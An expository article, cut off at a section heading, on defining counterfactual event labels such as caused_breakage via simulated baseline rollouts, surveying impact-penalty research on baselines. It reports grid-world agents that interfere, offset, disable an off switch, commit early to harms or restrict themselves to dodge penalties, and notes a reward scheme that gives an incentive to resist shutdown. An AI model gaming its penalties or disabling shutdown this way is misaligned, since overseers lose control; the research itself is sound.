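# Counterfactual event labels from simulated baseline rollouts

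## What a counterfactual event label is and why it needs a simulation

A counterfactual event label is a true-or-false statement about the conduct of an agent, such as a robot, a driving system or a piece of software. It is true when a certain event happened and would not have happened had the agent behaved in some specified other way, called the baseline. Such labels are useful when a requirement, such as "do not cause harm", concerns the difference the agent made rather than the final state. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from the counterfactual comparative account, which it describes as the most widely accepted definition of harm. Under this account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. Training or checking a machine against such a definition requires finding out what would have happened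 if it had acted differently. Those events never took place, so there is no record of them and they have to be simulated.

Suppose a warehouse robot takes a short aisle between two shelves, and in 30% of the runs in which it does so a crate falls and breaks. When the robot stands still, the vibration of a passing forklift breaks the crate in 20% of runs. Now take a single run in which the robot took the short aisle and the crate broke. The label for this run, caused_breakage, is true if the crate broke and would not have broken under the baseline, and false otherwise. Here the baseline is a robot that stands still from the start, though a different baseline could change the label.

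The evidence from the run is its trace, the recorded sequence of states and actions. At step 0 the robot stands at the loading bay, at step 5 it enters the aisle, at step 12 the crate hits the floor. Requirements over such raw records would be unwieldy, so engineers first translate the record into atomic propositions, which are basic true-or-false statements about a moment in the trace, such as in_aisle or broken. The procedure that decides which of them hold at each moment is the labelling function. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, define it as a function from a state, an action and the next state to a set of propositions, and illustrate it with an office on a 12-by-9 grid. A step onto the square with the coffee machine gets the label "coffee"; a step onto bare floor gets the empty set. The task is to visit the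 coffee machine and then the office, and a successful run comes out as: nothing, coffee, nothing, nothing, office. (They call the record of states and actions a history and keep the word "trace" for the sequence of labels. Usage differs from author to author.)

A world model is a simulator, hand-built or learned, that predicts what follows from a state and an action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines it more strictly as a compressed model of the physical world's state transitions, built with finite computing resources. The paper includes the word "finite" on the grounds that no engineered system can replicate the full complexity of nature. Any world model will therefore be wrong somewhere. A rollout is one simulated course of events, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next state from the current state and an action, using each prediction as the new current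 state until the run ends.

*MACIE* (2025), a method for working out what each agent contributed to a group's behaviour, follows much the same steps as the basic recipe for a counterfactual label. Its user picks a baseline policy, which may be random actions, no action, or an earlier and worse version of the agent. The method then replaces the agent's actions with the baseline's at every step, lets the other agents and the environment respond, scores the outcome, and repeats the process several times. In the warehouse example, this means starting the simulated robot at the loading bay, feeding "stand still" into the model at every step, and checking whether the crate is intact at the end.

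### Why the trace is not enough

The labels in the coffee task need no simulation, because anyone can read "coffee" off the step the agent took. No rule can determine caused_breakage from the trace alone, even one that uses how close the robot came to the shelf and how soon afterwards the crate fell.

Suppose two warehouses have the same layout, robot and forklift timetable. In the northern warehouse, the forklift alone never moves the crate, while in the southern one it always brings the crate down. When the robot takes the short aisle, it brings the crate down at step 12 in both warehouses, and the two traces have the same states and actions. The correct label is true in the north, where the crate would have stayed on its shelf without the robot, and false in the south, where it would have fallen anyway. Any function of the trace alone gives both warehouses the same label, so it gets at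 least one of them wrong.

Recording more data does not solve this problem in general, because two environments can agree on everything that follows from the robot's actions and differ only in what would have happened if it had stood still, which no sensor can record. Even where more data would help, using it takes knowledge of how the environment works. If the southern floor is softer, for example, a sensor could add its stiffness to the trace, and a rule could then tell the two traces apart. But whoever writes that rule has to know that a soft floor and a passing forklift together make a crate fall, and that knowledge is already a small world model.

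Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general result of this sort. They distinguish categorical facts, about what is the case, from modal facts, about what could or could not be the case, and note that an ordinary reward function depends only on categorical facts. Their example of a modal instruction is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which does not require the agent ever to return. They define a modal reward as one that depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition function, which specifies what follows each action in each state. They prove that in any single environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies exactly as the modal reward does. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on the transition function has no effect on how it ranks policies.

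The warehouse fits both halves, at least by analogy, since a baseline that starts at the beginning of the run also depends on the history, which goes slightly beyond their definition. For the southern warehouse alone, someone could write a correct rule that never blames the robot for this crate, but the rule would become wrong when the robot moved north. Skalse and Abate add that writing such a rule is laborious and takes detailed knowledge of the environment, which defeats much of the purpose of having an agent learn.

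Richens and colleagues reach a related conclusion about harm. They call an objective factual if it can be computed from the context, the action and the outcome alone. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action would serve the user at least as well in expectation while causing less expected harm. Under a mild condition on the user's preferences, they prove that for every factual objective, the environment can change in some way that may lead an agent maximising that objective to choose strictly harmful actions, even if the agent can retrain after the change. The proof doesn't show how common such changes are, and a robot that always works in one unchanging building might never meet one. But it does show that adding more human feedback to an ordinary reward can't guarantee that a robot will avoid harm in every environment.

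### Writing the answer into the trace

A label that cannot be derived from the trace can still be added to it. After the run, the labelling function simulates the baseline and compares the two outcomes. If the crate broke in the actual run but stayed whole in the simulation, the function adds caused_breakage to the set of propositions that hold at step 12, where it is treated like any other entry.

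This lets us write the requirement as an ordinary formula in linear temporal logic, a standard language for requirements over time. The logic works on traces in which each position carries a set of atomic propositions. Under the rules in *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023), a proposition holds at a position if it belongs to the set there, and the operator G, for "globally", requires that something hold at every position. "Never caused_breakage" is then G ¬caused_breakage, and a program can check it by going through the sets one by one. A robot that stands still all night violates the plainer formula G ¬broken, "the crate never breaks", in 20% of runs without causing the breakage. Against a baseline of standing still, it never violates G ¬caused_breakage, provided that the simulated forklift behaves as the real one did.

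The counterfactual could also go into the logic itself. Finkbeiner and Siber add operators for statements such as "if this input had been off at the first step, the system would not have reached an error". To evaluate this statement, a program has to consider the traces in which the input was off and, among these, look at the ones most similar to the actual trace. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) later applies the idea to a hiring system. The requirement is that whenever an applicant gets no offer, the applicant knows some other attributes that would have led to one. The similarity relation compares three traces at a time, which makes it a hyperproperty, a property that relates several traces to each other. For systems with finitely many states, an algorithm can always decide whether such a requirement holds. However, the engineer needs a finite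 model of the system, a formal definition of similarity, and specialised tools.

Once an event has a label, ordinary tools can handle it, such as a reward machine, a finite-state machine that reads labels step by step and outputs reward. The choice of baseline, the world model and the assumptions about chance are still needed, but they are now inside the labelling function, where a reader of the formula does not see them. *Do It for HER* (2026), a paper on specifying rewards in a richer logic, makes the general criticism that the mapping from states to propositions needs a separate implementation, and that the structure of a task can end up hidden in such black-box components. For example, two engineers can agree to the formula "never caused_breakage" and mean different things by it.

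Parac and colleagues stress that real labelling functions are noisy, because sensors and recognition models make mistakes, and that errors in detecting events lead to learning the wrong reward machines. Someone can check a label such as broken by looking at the crate, but a mistaken caused_breakage is harder to catch because it also depends on what would have happened to the crate otherwise, which nobody can observe.

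### Prediction, intervention and counterfactual

People use "what if" to ask several different questions, and a simulator that answers one well may be useless for another. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes the standard classification of these questions, computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, as seeing, doing and imagining.

Prediction means estimating what will happen, and past records are enough for it. Someone who has watched the warehouse for a year and sees the robot turn into the short aisle can put the chance of a broken crate at 30%. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example of a shop that can learn from its sales data that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, without knowing why.

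Intervention is the question of what would happen, in general, under another action. For example, if the manager orders the robot to stand still, crates will break in 20% of runs. Records alone may give the wrong answer. If the robot had mostly stood still on quiet nights, when no forklift was out, the logs would make standing still look safer than it is. We can answer the question with an experiment or with a world model that correctly predicts what follows from each action.

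The counterfactual question is what would have happened in this particular run. For example, it could be whether that crate would have survived that night, given the forklift's speed and the crate's angle. No experiment can answer this, because the broken crate cannot go through the same night again. The 2018 paper makes the same point about drug trials, where patients who received the drug cannot go back and repeat the trial without it. A counterfactual event label answers the counterfactual question, so neither the logs nor tests in the warehouse can produce it.

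Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, show that predictions, interventions and counterfactuals are close in form. Their logic expresses all three with a single operator for the probability that a requirement would hold if a change had taken effect some number of steps ago. With no change and zero steps, the query is an ordinary prediction. With a change at zero steps, such as "stop the robot now", it is an intervention. With the same change five steps back, it is a counterfactual, and the calculation must also account for what the five recorded steps reveal about the circumstances.

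Knowing the average effects of interventions is not enough to tell what would have happened in a single run. Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so 80% survive again. A trial that compares survival rates cannot distinguish the two treatments. But treatment 1 never kills a patient who would have lived without it, while treatment 2, in their causal model, does so in 10% of cases. Similarly, we can't tell from the warehouse figures of 30% and 20% whether the forklift would have broken the crate that broke behind the robot.

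The gap exists for simulators as well. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on world models for robot arms, compares two models of a pair of actions. In the first model, both actions lead to the same random state U. In the second, one action leads to U and the other to −U. Since U comes from a bell curve centred on zero, each action taken alone has the same spread of results in both models, so testing one action at a time cannot distinguish them. But for a given U, swapping the actions changes the outcome by twice U in the second model and has no effect in the first.

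A plain rollout of the baseline, with a fresh forklift drawn at random, answers the intervention question. In a thousand such rollouts, about 200 crates break. That answer is correct, but the label needs a simulation that holds fixed the hidden disturbance, meaning the chance factors outside the agent's control that helped produce the actual outcome. The simulation's maker first has to infer these factors from the trace. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* illustrates the requirement with a robot's grasp, where changing the direction of the grasp should change the object's later motion but not its mass or friction. Kazemi and Paoletti note that one cannot rely on random simulation to reproduce a rare run. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, instead use world models that take the observed run as input and predict its alternative under the same randomness. They find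 such models easier to learn than ordinary ones in settings where the environment's own evolution is harder to predict than the changes the agent causes. A warehouse full of other people's forklifts may well be such a setting, though they did not test it.

Making a label therefore requires several decisions. The maker has to choose what the agent should have done instead, and how to turn the two courses of events into one verdict, including for crates that would have broken later, less badly, or through a cause that the robot prevented. When chance plays a part, the maker also has to decide what stays the same between the two courses. For training, the maker has to work out how many rollouts the budget allows and where to use them. With software agents, the maker can also restore a saved state and run the real program again. Finally, the maker has to measure how much the simulator's errors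 change the labels, stop the agent from exploiting those errors, and decide in which settings to trust the result.

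## Choosing the baseline

Definitions of harm usually don't specify the alternative conduct to compare against, so whoever makes the label has to choose it. For example, the formula for harm in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes the default decision as an input and returns a number for any default, even an unreasonable one.

Most of what researchers know about choosing a baseline comes from work on side effects, the damage an agent does while pursuing its goal because nobody thought to forbid it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) adds a penalty to the agent's reward, which becomes r − β·d(s; s′), where r is the task reward, s is the state the agent has reached, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. An event label replaces d with a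 narrower comparison, whether a particular event occurred in the actual course of events but not in the baseline. Whoever designs the label still has to choose s′, and can learn from the ways penalised agents have misbehaved.

### The starting state

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. The crate is whole at step 0, so caused_breakage is true whenever the crate ends up broken, including the 20% of runs in which the robot stands still and the forklift breaks it. A robot that learned to avoid the label would therefore have a reason to block the forklift.

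Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, and built a small grid world to produce it. A conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a customer eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent can get to its goal square in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Eating the dish can't be undone, so a penalty for moving away from the starting state gives the agent a reason to knock the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it.

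In their review of this literature, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) drop the starting state as a candidate baseline because of interference. It is still usable where only the agent changes anything, such as when a robot is alone in a locked storeroom.

### Inaction from the start

The inaction baseline removes this problem, because the customer eats the sushi in both courses of events. But inaction can be defined in more than one way. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the actual world with one in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the agent on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The agent should then keep the world where the signal got through close to the one where it did not. Krakovna and colleagues use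 a simpler version, in which the agent is present but takes a "no-op" at every step, which has the same effect as switching it off for that step.

The two versions can differ because an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. Forklift drivers may steer around a robot that stands at the loading bay. In a warehouse that never bought a robot, somebody might have fetched the goods by hand and bumped the same shelf. The "never turned on" baseline also depends on what people would do next. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that if the signal to turn the agent on were blocked, the designers would probably try again. They suggest sealing the agent off so that nobody can see whether it is running, which at least keeps people's reactions the same in both worlds.

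Over a long run, small differences can also make events diverge from the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob, which decides a close election. They argue that such an effect should not count as high impact, since any number of small things could have swung the result, and they look instead for changes that could be predicted in advance. Lindner and colleagues add that in environments this sensitive every action leads far from the baseline, so an agent under a strong penalty for deviating may do nothing.

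Using inaction from the start as the baseline also creates a bad incentive, called offsetting. In Krakovna and colleagues' second grid world, a vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so once the agent has saved it, the world differs from the baseline at every later step, and the agent is penalized each time. Its best plan is to take the vase off, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt.

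With an event label, the same baseline neither rewards nor discourages breaking something that would have broken anyway. Suppose the robot pulls a loose crate back from the edge just before the forklift would have shaken it down, and then drops it. The crate breaks both in the actual events and in the baseline, so caused_breakage is false.

### Inaction at the last step

The stepwise inaction baseline keeps all the agent's actions except the last, which it replaces with doing nothing. Once the vase is off the belt, it is also off in the baseline, so putting it back no longer reduces the penalty. The customer eats the sushi both in the baseline and in what actually happens, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to interfere.

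A baseline that replaces only the most recent action misses delayed effects. Suppose the robot nudges the shelf at step 9 and the crate topples at step 12. If the labelling function replaces only the action just before the fall with doing nothing, the crate still falls, so the label is false even though the nudge caused the fall. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same failure for an agent that puts a vase on the belt. By the time the vase breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline.

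After each action, the simulator runs two inaction rollouts, in which the agent does nothing, and compares them. One starts from the state the action produced, and the other from the state a no-op would have produced. In the comparison at step 9, the crate falls after the nudge but stays up after the no-op, so the labelling function can attach caused_breakage to the nudge rather than to the crash three steps later.

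The length of these rollouts is also a choice. Krakovna and colleagues compare the two futures at every later step and sum the results, with weights that shrink over time. They note that an earlier version by Turner and colleagues compared the futures at a single later step and so missed anything that happened afterwards. Lindner and colleagues object to the no-ops inside the rollout. If a simulated robot can't act after it jumps, it can't land properly, so a safe jump looks like a fall. They propose continuing the rollout with another policy, such as the agent's current one.

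### The grid-world comparison of 2018

Krakovna and colleagues compared the starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction as baselines, using agents trained by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of how good each action is in each state. They combined each baseline with three deviation measures. Unreachability is how hard it is to get back from the current state to the baseline state. Relative reachability is the average, over all states, of how much harder each one is to reach from the current state than from the baseline. Attainable utility uses a set of reward functions instead of states and measures how much reward the agent could still obtain under each. Some variants counted only losses, while others counted any change. Discounted variants also counted a delay in reaching a state as a loss, while undiscounted ones considered only whether the agent could reach it at all.

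Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, the last 1,000 without random exploration. The researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled the scores so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant the behaviour the environment was designed to provoke.

In the sushi world, an agent without any penalty scored 0.8. Agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility with the starting-state baseline scored 0 because they removed the dish. An agent penalized using unreachability with the same baseline did not interfere, but only because it could never return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not influence its behavior. All measures did nearly perfectly with the inaction and stepwise baselines.

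In the vase world, the starting-state baseline did well and the inaction baseline did badly. With the inaction baseline, every penalty that counted any change led the agent to put the vase back, and so did unreachability and relative reachability with discounting. The variants that counted only irreversible losses did not, because they don't penalize taking a vase off a belt, which is reversible. No penalty led to offsetting with the stepwise baseline.

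A third world showed that a failure can come from the measure rather than the baseline. The agent had to push a box out of its way. One route left the box stuck in a corner, and a slightly longer one left it movable. Unreachability failed with every baseline because it gives the maximum penalty to any irreversible move, large or small. The other two measures succeeded with every baseline.

A fourth world had an off switch that the agent could disable to avoid interruption. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under both relative reachability and attainable utility when these measures counted only losses. There were no stepwise results for this world because the rollout method assumed a deterministic environment.

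Overall, the stepwise inaction baseline with relative reachability or attainable utility performed best, along with the inaction baseline with undiscounted relative reachability. These results show that a baseline can cause a given kind of misbehaviour, but not how often it would in a real building. The researchers designed the worlds to bring out the faults, gave the agent a perfect simulator of inaction, and tuned β for each penalty using a score of the designer's true preferences, which no one has in practice.

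They also said that exact relative reachability was infeasible in anything more complex than a grid world. Seven years later, *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still judged impact measures limited to relatively simple environments, in particular because they require the agent to observe the state. An event label requires less information because it compares one event rather than the whole state, but the simulation still needs a starting state.

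### Harms already in motion

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), which Krakovna posted under her forum name, describes a problem with stepwise inaction that rollouts do not solve. Until then, stepwise inaction had looked like the best choice. In the post's main example, an agent drives along a straight road and earns a reward at the far end. It has to accelerate to start moving, and then continues at constant speed if it does nothing. A red light and a pedestrian crossing the road are ahead of it.

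When the agent accelerates, the rollouts work as intended. In them, the car hits the pedestrian if the agent accelerates and then does nothing, but not if it never accelerates, so the agent receives a penalty for the predicted collision. But it receives this penalty whether or not it later brakes. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so driving through the light adds no further penalty, while stopping would probably add one because it departs from the default.

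If we turn this into event labels, a driver who stops at the light and a driver who runs it and kills someone both get caused_injury when they accelerate, and neither gets it again. An agent could exploit this by committing early to a harm that it wants to be free to cause later. A baseline of inaction from the start labels both drivers correctly. In that baseline the car never moves and hits nobody, so the label is true only for the driver who ran the light.

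In Lindner and colleagues' version of the open-door example, the agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and wind through the open door can knock over a vase in the house. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it. Closing the door is offsetting, since it undoes the agent's own earlier action, but here we want the agent to do it. The post concludes that offsetting is bad when it undoes the purpose of the task, as with the vase on the belt, and good when it undoes something the agent did only as a means, as with the door.

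Naiff and Goel think it is good to have some incentive to reverse one's effects soon afterwards, but that reversing a change made long ago may do severe harm, since other people may have made decisions that depend on it. They describe one compromise, judging a whole stretch of conduct against inaction from the beginning of that stretch, which allows offsetting only within it.

Vika proposes returning to the baseline of inaction from the start and changing the task reward instead, so that the agent earns its reward in every state where the task remains done. In the vase world, the agent would earn a reward at each step the vase is intact, so putting the vase back on the belt would lose it more in reward than it saves in penalty. If the designer cannot change the reward this way, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state each time the agent earns a reward, provided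 that rewards are rare and mark real completion of the task.

Lindner and colleagues agree with the diagnosis but find three faults with rewarding the completed state. First, the states that follow completion can also have bad side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may make the agent ignore them. Second, many tasks have no point of completion. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward while the task stays done has a reason to resist shutdown. They suggest using a causal graph of the environment to identify the consequences of reaching the goal, then letting the agent undo any effects except those. This works only for tasks with a goal state, and they conclude that offsetting is still unsolved.

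Choosing a baseline is somewhat easier for a label than for a penalty, because a label doesn't have to encourage good behaviour at every step. For a single check after the run, the main problem is that the agent can save something and then destroy it without the breakage being attributed to it. Restarting the baseline after the rescue fixes this. Once the robot has pulled a loose crate to safety, the baseline restarts with the crate safe, so if the robot then drops and breaks it, caused_breakage is true.

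### The charge of dynamic inconsistency

In the same month, Stuart Armstrong made a different complaint in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, a post whose title originally named the stepwise inaction baseline. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices. Outside a few special fields, we expect agents not to do this, because others can take reward from those that do without giving anything in return.

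In his example, a robot on a grid earns a reward when it first steps on a blue button. The penalty is attainable utility with a single extra goal, reaching a red button, so it penalizes any step that changes how quickly the robot could get there. The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps and passes within three squares of the red one. A detour of forty-six steps never comes closer than seven squares. If the robot can disable its own ability to move south for a number of turns, with no loss beyond a single penalty, it can then walk straight to the blue button without further penalty, because while the block lasts its position doesn't affect when it could reach the red button. The robot didn't need to go south, so the block restricts only what it could have done.

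The post extends the argument to the starting-state and inaction baselines, so it gives no reason to prefer one baseline to another. A follow-up a few days later, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Armstrong, 2020), attributes the inconsistency to the penalty's dependence on the best policy the agent could follow from each state, not to the stepwise baseline's starting afresh at each turn. Without this optimisation in the penalty, the agent is more or less consistent. According to the follow-up, however, the agent's self-restriction can be described either as a change in its available actions or as a change in the state of the world. Under the second description, the agent counts as consistent while doing much the same thing.

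This objection mostly doesn't apply to event labels. A label such as caused_breakage depends on what would happen under one fixed behavior, such as standing still, and the robot cannot change that behavior by limiting its own options. The objection would apply if the baseline were "the best the robot could have done".

### Default policies

Doing nothing is usually harmless for a warehouse robot but can be dangerous in a moving car. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Compared with that baseline, the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it too. Lindner and colleagues add that a baseline of inaction from the start is no safer if the agent takes over from a human driver at speed.

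The alternative is a default policy, such as following the road or braking to a halt, and researchers have trained agents with braking policies as the baseline. Someone who knows the task has to write the policy, which is slow and not always possible. Lindner and colleagues call safe baselines for continuous control an open problem that researchers must solve before they can use impact penalties there. Comparing an agent with a default policy also misses any damage that the policy would cause too. If braking on a motorway would have caused a pile-up, an agent that causes an equally bad pile-up by careless steering is not labelled as causing harm.

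Choosing a baseline is easier for software agents that send emails or move money, because their harmful actions often have similar but harmless alternatives. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, a working paper on insuring such agents, Chen (2026) pairs every consequential action with a "safe default" that keeps the same intent and commits the user to as little as possible. The default for "send email" is to save a draft, for "pay invoice" it is to draft a payment for approval, and for deleting a database table it is to log the proposed deletion without carrying it out. The agent pays a charge equal to the risk of loss if it acts minus the risk if it takes the default, with the same policy in control afterwards in both cases. If the action lowers the risk, the charge is zero.

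Chen fixes the pairing in the contract beforehand, because an operator who could choose the default after seeing the charge would pick whichever made the charge smallest. Fixing the baseline in advance makes sense for labels too, since a team under pressure to report few incidents would be tempted to choose the baseline that produced the fewest.

The paper proves theorems about these charges and leaves experiments to a companion, so we do not know how the pairing performs in practice. The defaults also have consequences. Not sending a safety warning, for example, can do more damage than sending it. What happens after "draft payment for approval" depends on whether a person would have approved the payment, so the simulation needs a model of that person.

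When several agents work together, the maker of the labels also has to decide whose inaction to simulate. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents in systems of many AI agents, replays the recorded events with one agent suppressed and leaves the others free to respond. If either of two agents could have done the damage alone, it still happens when only one is suppressed, so each looks blameless. An adversary can produce this result on purpose by spreading an act over redundant agents, which *HANSARD* calls laundering. To address this, it compares the harm prevented by suppressing the whole group with the harm prevented by suppressing agents one at a time. A large gap indicates that the combination produced the harm, but it does not determine how to divide the responsibility.

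Another option is to compare the agent with the human it works for. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Vanessa Kosoy's proposal to use the expected performance of an agent that hands every decision to the human as the reference value. Kosoy's baseline is a standard for how well the agent performs rather than how much it changes its surroundings, but it could also be used for labels. In the warehouse, the baseline rollout would be one in which the robot asks the shift manager what to do at every step. The labels would then leave out any harm that the manager would also have done.

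Medicine already has a default baseline in the standard of care, the treatment that current practice prescribes. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows that this baseline can cause problems when the standard changes. In its hypothetical example of latent tuberculosis, one sixth of untreated patients die within a year and the others stay as they are. Strong antibiotics cure half the patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with an extensively drug-resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure one sixth without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant infection.

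Suppose doctors switch treatments whenever the new one helps at least as many patients as it harms, compared with the current one. They switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then from strong to weak, because at least half of patients do better each time. Yet at least two thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, so the same rule would send the doctors back to no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average outcomes, which can't produce such a cycle and are the same for all three options in this example. But averages don't show whether a particular patient was harmed, which a label must record. Whoever makes the labels can keep the baseline from drifting by using the same standard for the whole period under study.

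*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares pairs of actions instead of using a fixed default. When one action does better on average than another, it counts a person as harmed if the better action gives her a worse outcome than the other would have. This identifies people whom a generally good policy hurts. The result is odd in the warehouse. Standing still breaks fewer crates on average than taking the short aisle, so the harmed crates are those that the forklift breaks while the robot stands still and that would have survived if the robot had taken the aisle.

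### What the agent was obliged to do

With any inaction baseline, an agent that does nothing never causes harm. That may be right for a bystander, but it is wrong for a lifeguard. Richens and colleagues illustrate the difference in the supplement to their paper on counterfactual harm. Alice keeps a set of golf clubs that Bob would have been happier to have. She owes him nothing, so the natural baseline is that she keeps them, and the harm is zero. If the baseline were that she gives him the clubs, keeping them would count as harm, which seems absurd. But if Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the baseline is that she hands them over, and keeping them harms him. Her action and Bob's outcome are the same in both cases, and only her duty differs.

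Suppose a warehouse robot's job is to steady any loose crate when the forklift goes past, and that steadying always works. If the robot stands idle, the crate breaks in 20% of runs. In the runs where it breaks, caused_breakage is false if the baseline is inaction and true if the baseline is steadying the crate, as the job requires.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a similar structure. Its grid world is based on a Chinese story about a boy, Sima Guang, who broke a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The task reward is only for reaching a goal, and the agent can smash vats along the way. In one layout, an occupied vat stood on the shortest path, and an agent trained on the task reward alone freed the trapped person in 98.7% of episodes because smashing the vat was quicker.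 Adding a penalty for side effects lowered the rate to 0.3%, and adding a further term that rewarded the agent for the trapped person's prospects raised it to 99.8%.

A penalty for changing the world can make an agent less helpful, even in situations where it used to help by accident. Tong and colleagues solved this with an extra reward rather than a different baseline. Another solution would be to measure the label against a duty to rescue, but someone would first have to define when that duty applies.

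A duty baseline also misses harm done by following the rules. In another of Richens and colleagues' examples, a doctor follows the guidelines and gives the prescribed treatment, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. If the baseline is the prescribed treatment, it matches what the doctor did, so the calculated harm is zero. They argue that what matters here is whether the treatment hurt the patient, so the baseline should be no treatment.

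Researchers disagree about whether one can choose a baseline without making a moral judgement. In the discussion under her post, Krakovna argues that one can. She says the baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, not what should happen, and to filter out effects that the agent did not cause. If someone dies while an agent is undeployed, for example, the death is not part of the agent's impact. She adds that specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment, which impact measures try to avoid. Richens and colleagues partly agree with her. They call the default action a point of comparison and liken it to the control group in a trial, whose treatment nobody assumes to be morally best.

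But their own examples count against the neutral view, because the choice of baseline in them depends on what Alice or the doctor owed. They also explain why two mechanical alternatives fail. A single universal default such as "do nothing" does not count the clerk as causing harm. Comparing each action with every alternative and taking the worst result counts too much as harm. By this test, treatment 1 in their drug example, which never kills anyone who would have lived untreated, harms the 16% of patients who die on it and would have survived on treatment 2.

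I think the dispute is narrower than either side suggests. If the only question is what the agent changed, and the agent has an obvious way of doing nothing, an engineer can use inaction as the baseline without taking a view on ethics. Once people use the label to assign responsibility, or the agent's job involves preventing harm, someone has to decide what the agent had a duty to do. Using a clinical guideline or an insurance contract only means that someone made that decision earlier. The label depends on that decision, so its name should show it, for example `caused_breakage_vs_inaction` or `caused_breakage_vs_duty`. In the same run, the first label can be false and the second true without contradiction.

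### Matching baselines to tasks

| Kind of task | Suitable baseline | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is the only source of change | Starting state | Nothing while the agent is alone; once others act, it counts their effects as the agent's |
| A short task among other people, where standing still is safe | Inaction from the start | Failures to help; destruction of something the agent has just saved |
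| Several tasks in a row, each with a clear end | Inaction, restarted after each completed task | Delayed harm from before the restart, unless rollouts cover it |
| Judging single actions | Stepwise inaction, with rollouts from both states | Failure to stop a harm that an earlier action set in motion |
| Driving and other continuous control | A default policy, such as following the lane or braking | Damage that the default policy would also have done |
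| Software agents that send, pay or delete | A low-commitment substitute for each action, fixed in advance | Losses from delay; what people would have done with the draft |
| Several agents working together | Inaction of the whole group, alongside inaction of each member | How to divide responsibility among the members |
| Treatment under an established standard | The standard of care, fixed for the period | Harm that the standard itself does |
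| A job that includes preventing harm | The conduct that the duty requires | Harm done by carrying out the duty; cases where people dispute the duty |

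## Turning two courses of events into a label

After choosing a baseline, the labeler simulates it to get a second course of events to compare with the trace. The label can then depend on how the labeler describes the event, how far ahead they compare the two courses, and the simulator's uncertainty about the baseline.

### The event and the horizon

Suppose the robot knocks down crate 7 and it breaks, while in the baseline the forklift shakes crate 3 loose and that one breaks instead. The label for "a crate broke" is false because that happens in both courses, but the label for "crate 7 broke" is true because that happens only in the actual course. Naming the crate is usually better, because the owner of crate 7 has lost something she would otherwise have kept.

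A description can also be too exact. Suppose the forklift would have broken crate 7 at step 11, but it waits for the robot to pass and breaks the crate at step 12 instead. The event "crate 7 broke at step 12" would not have happened without the robot, so its label is true, even though the robot delayed the break by one step. To avoid this, the labelling function can compare the crate's state at the same step in both courses and make the label true wherever the crate is broken in the trace and whole in the baseline. The delayed crate never meets this condition, because it is whole in the trace at step 11 and broken in both courses from step 12 on.

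The horizon is how long the crate has to survive in the baseline. If the robot breaks a crate at step 12 and the forklift would have broken it at step 20, the label is true when the comparison is made at step 12 and false when it is made at step 30. An unlimited horizon is useless because every crate breaks eventually, so the label would always be false. A sensible horizon ends when the crate's condition stops mattering, such as when a lorry collects the crates at step 25. The label is then false if the forklift was due at step 20, since the owner would have received a broken crate anyway, but true if it was due at step 40, since she would have received an intact one.

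### From yes or no to an amount

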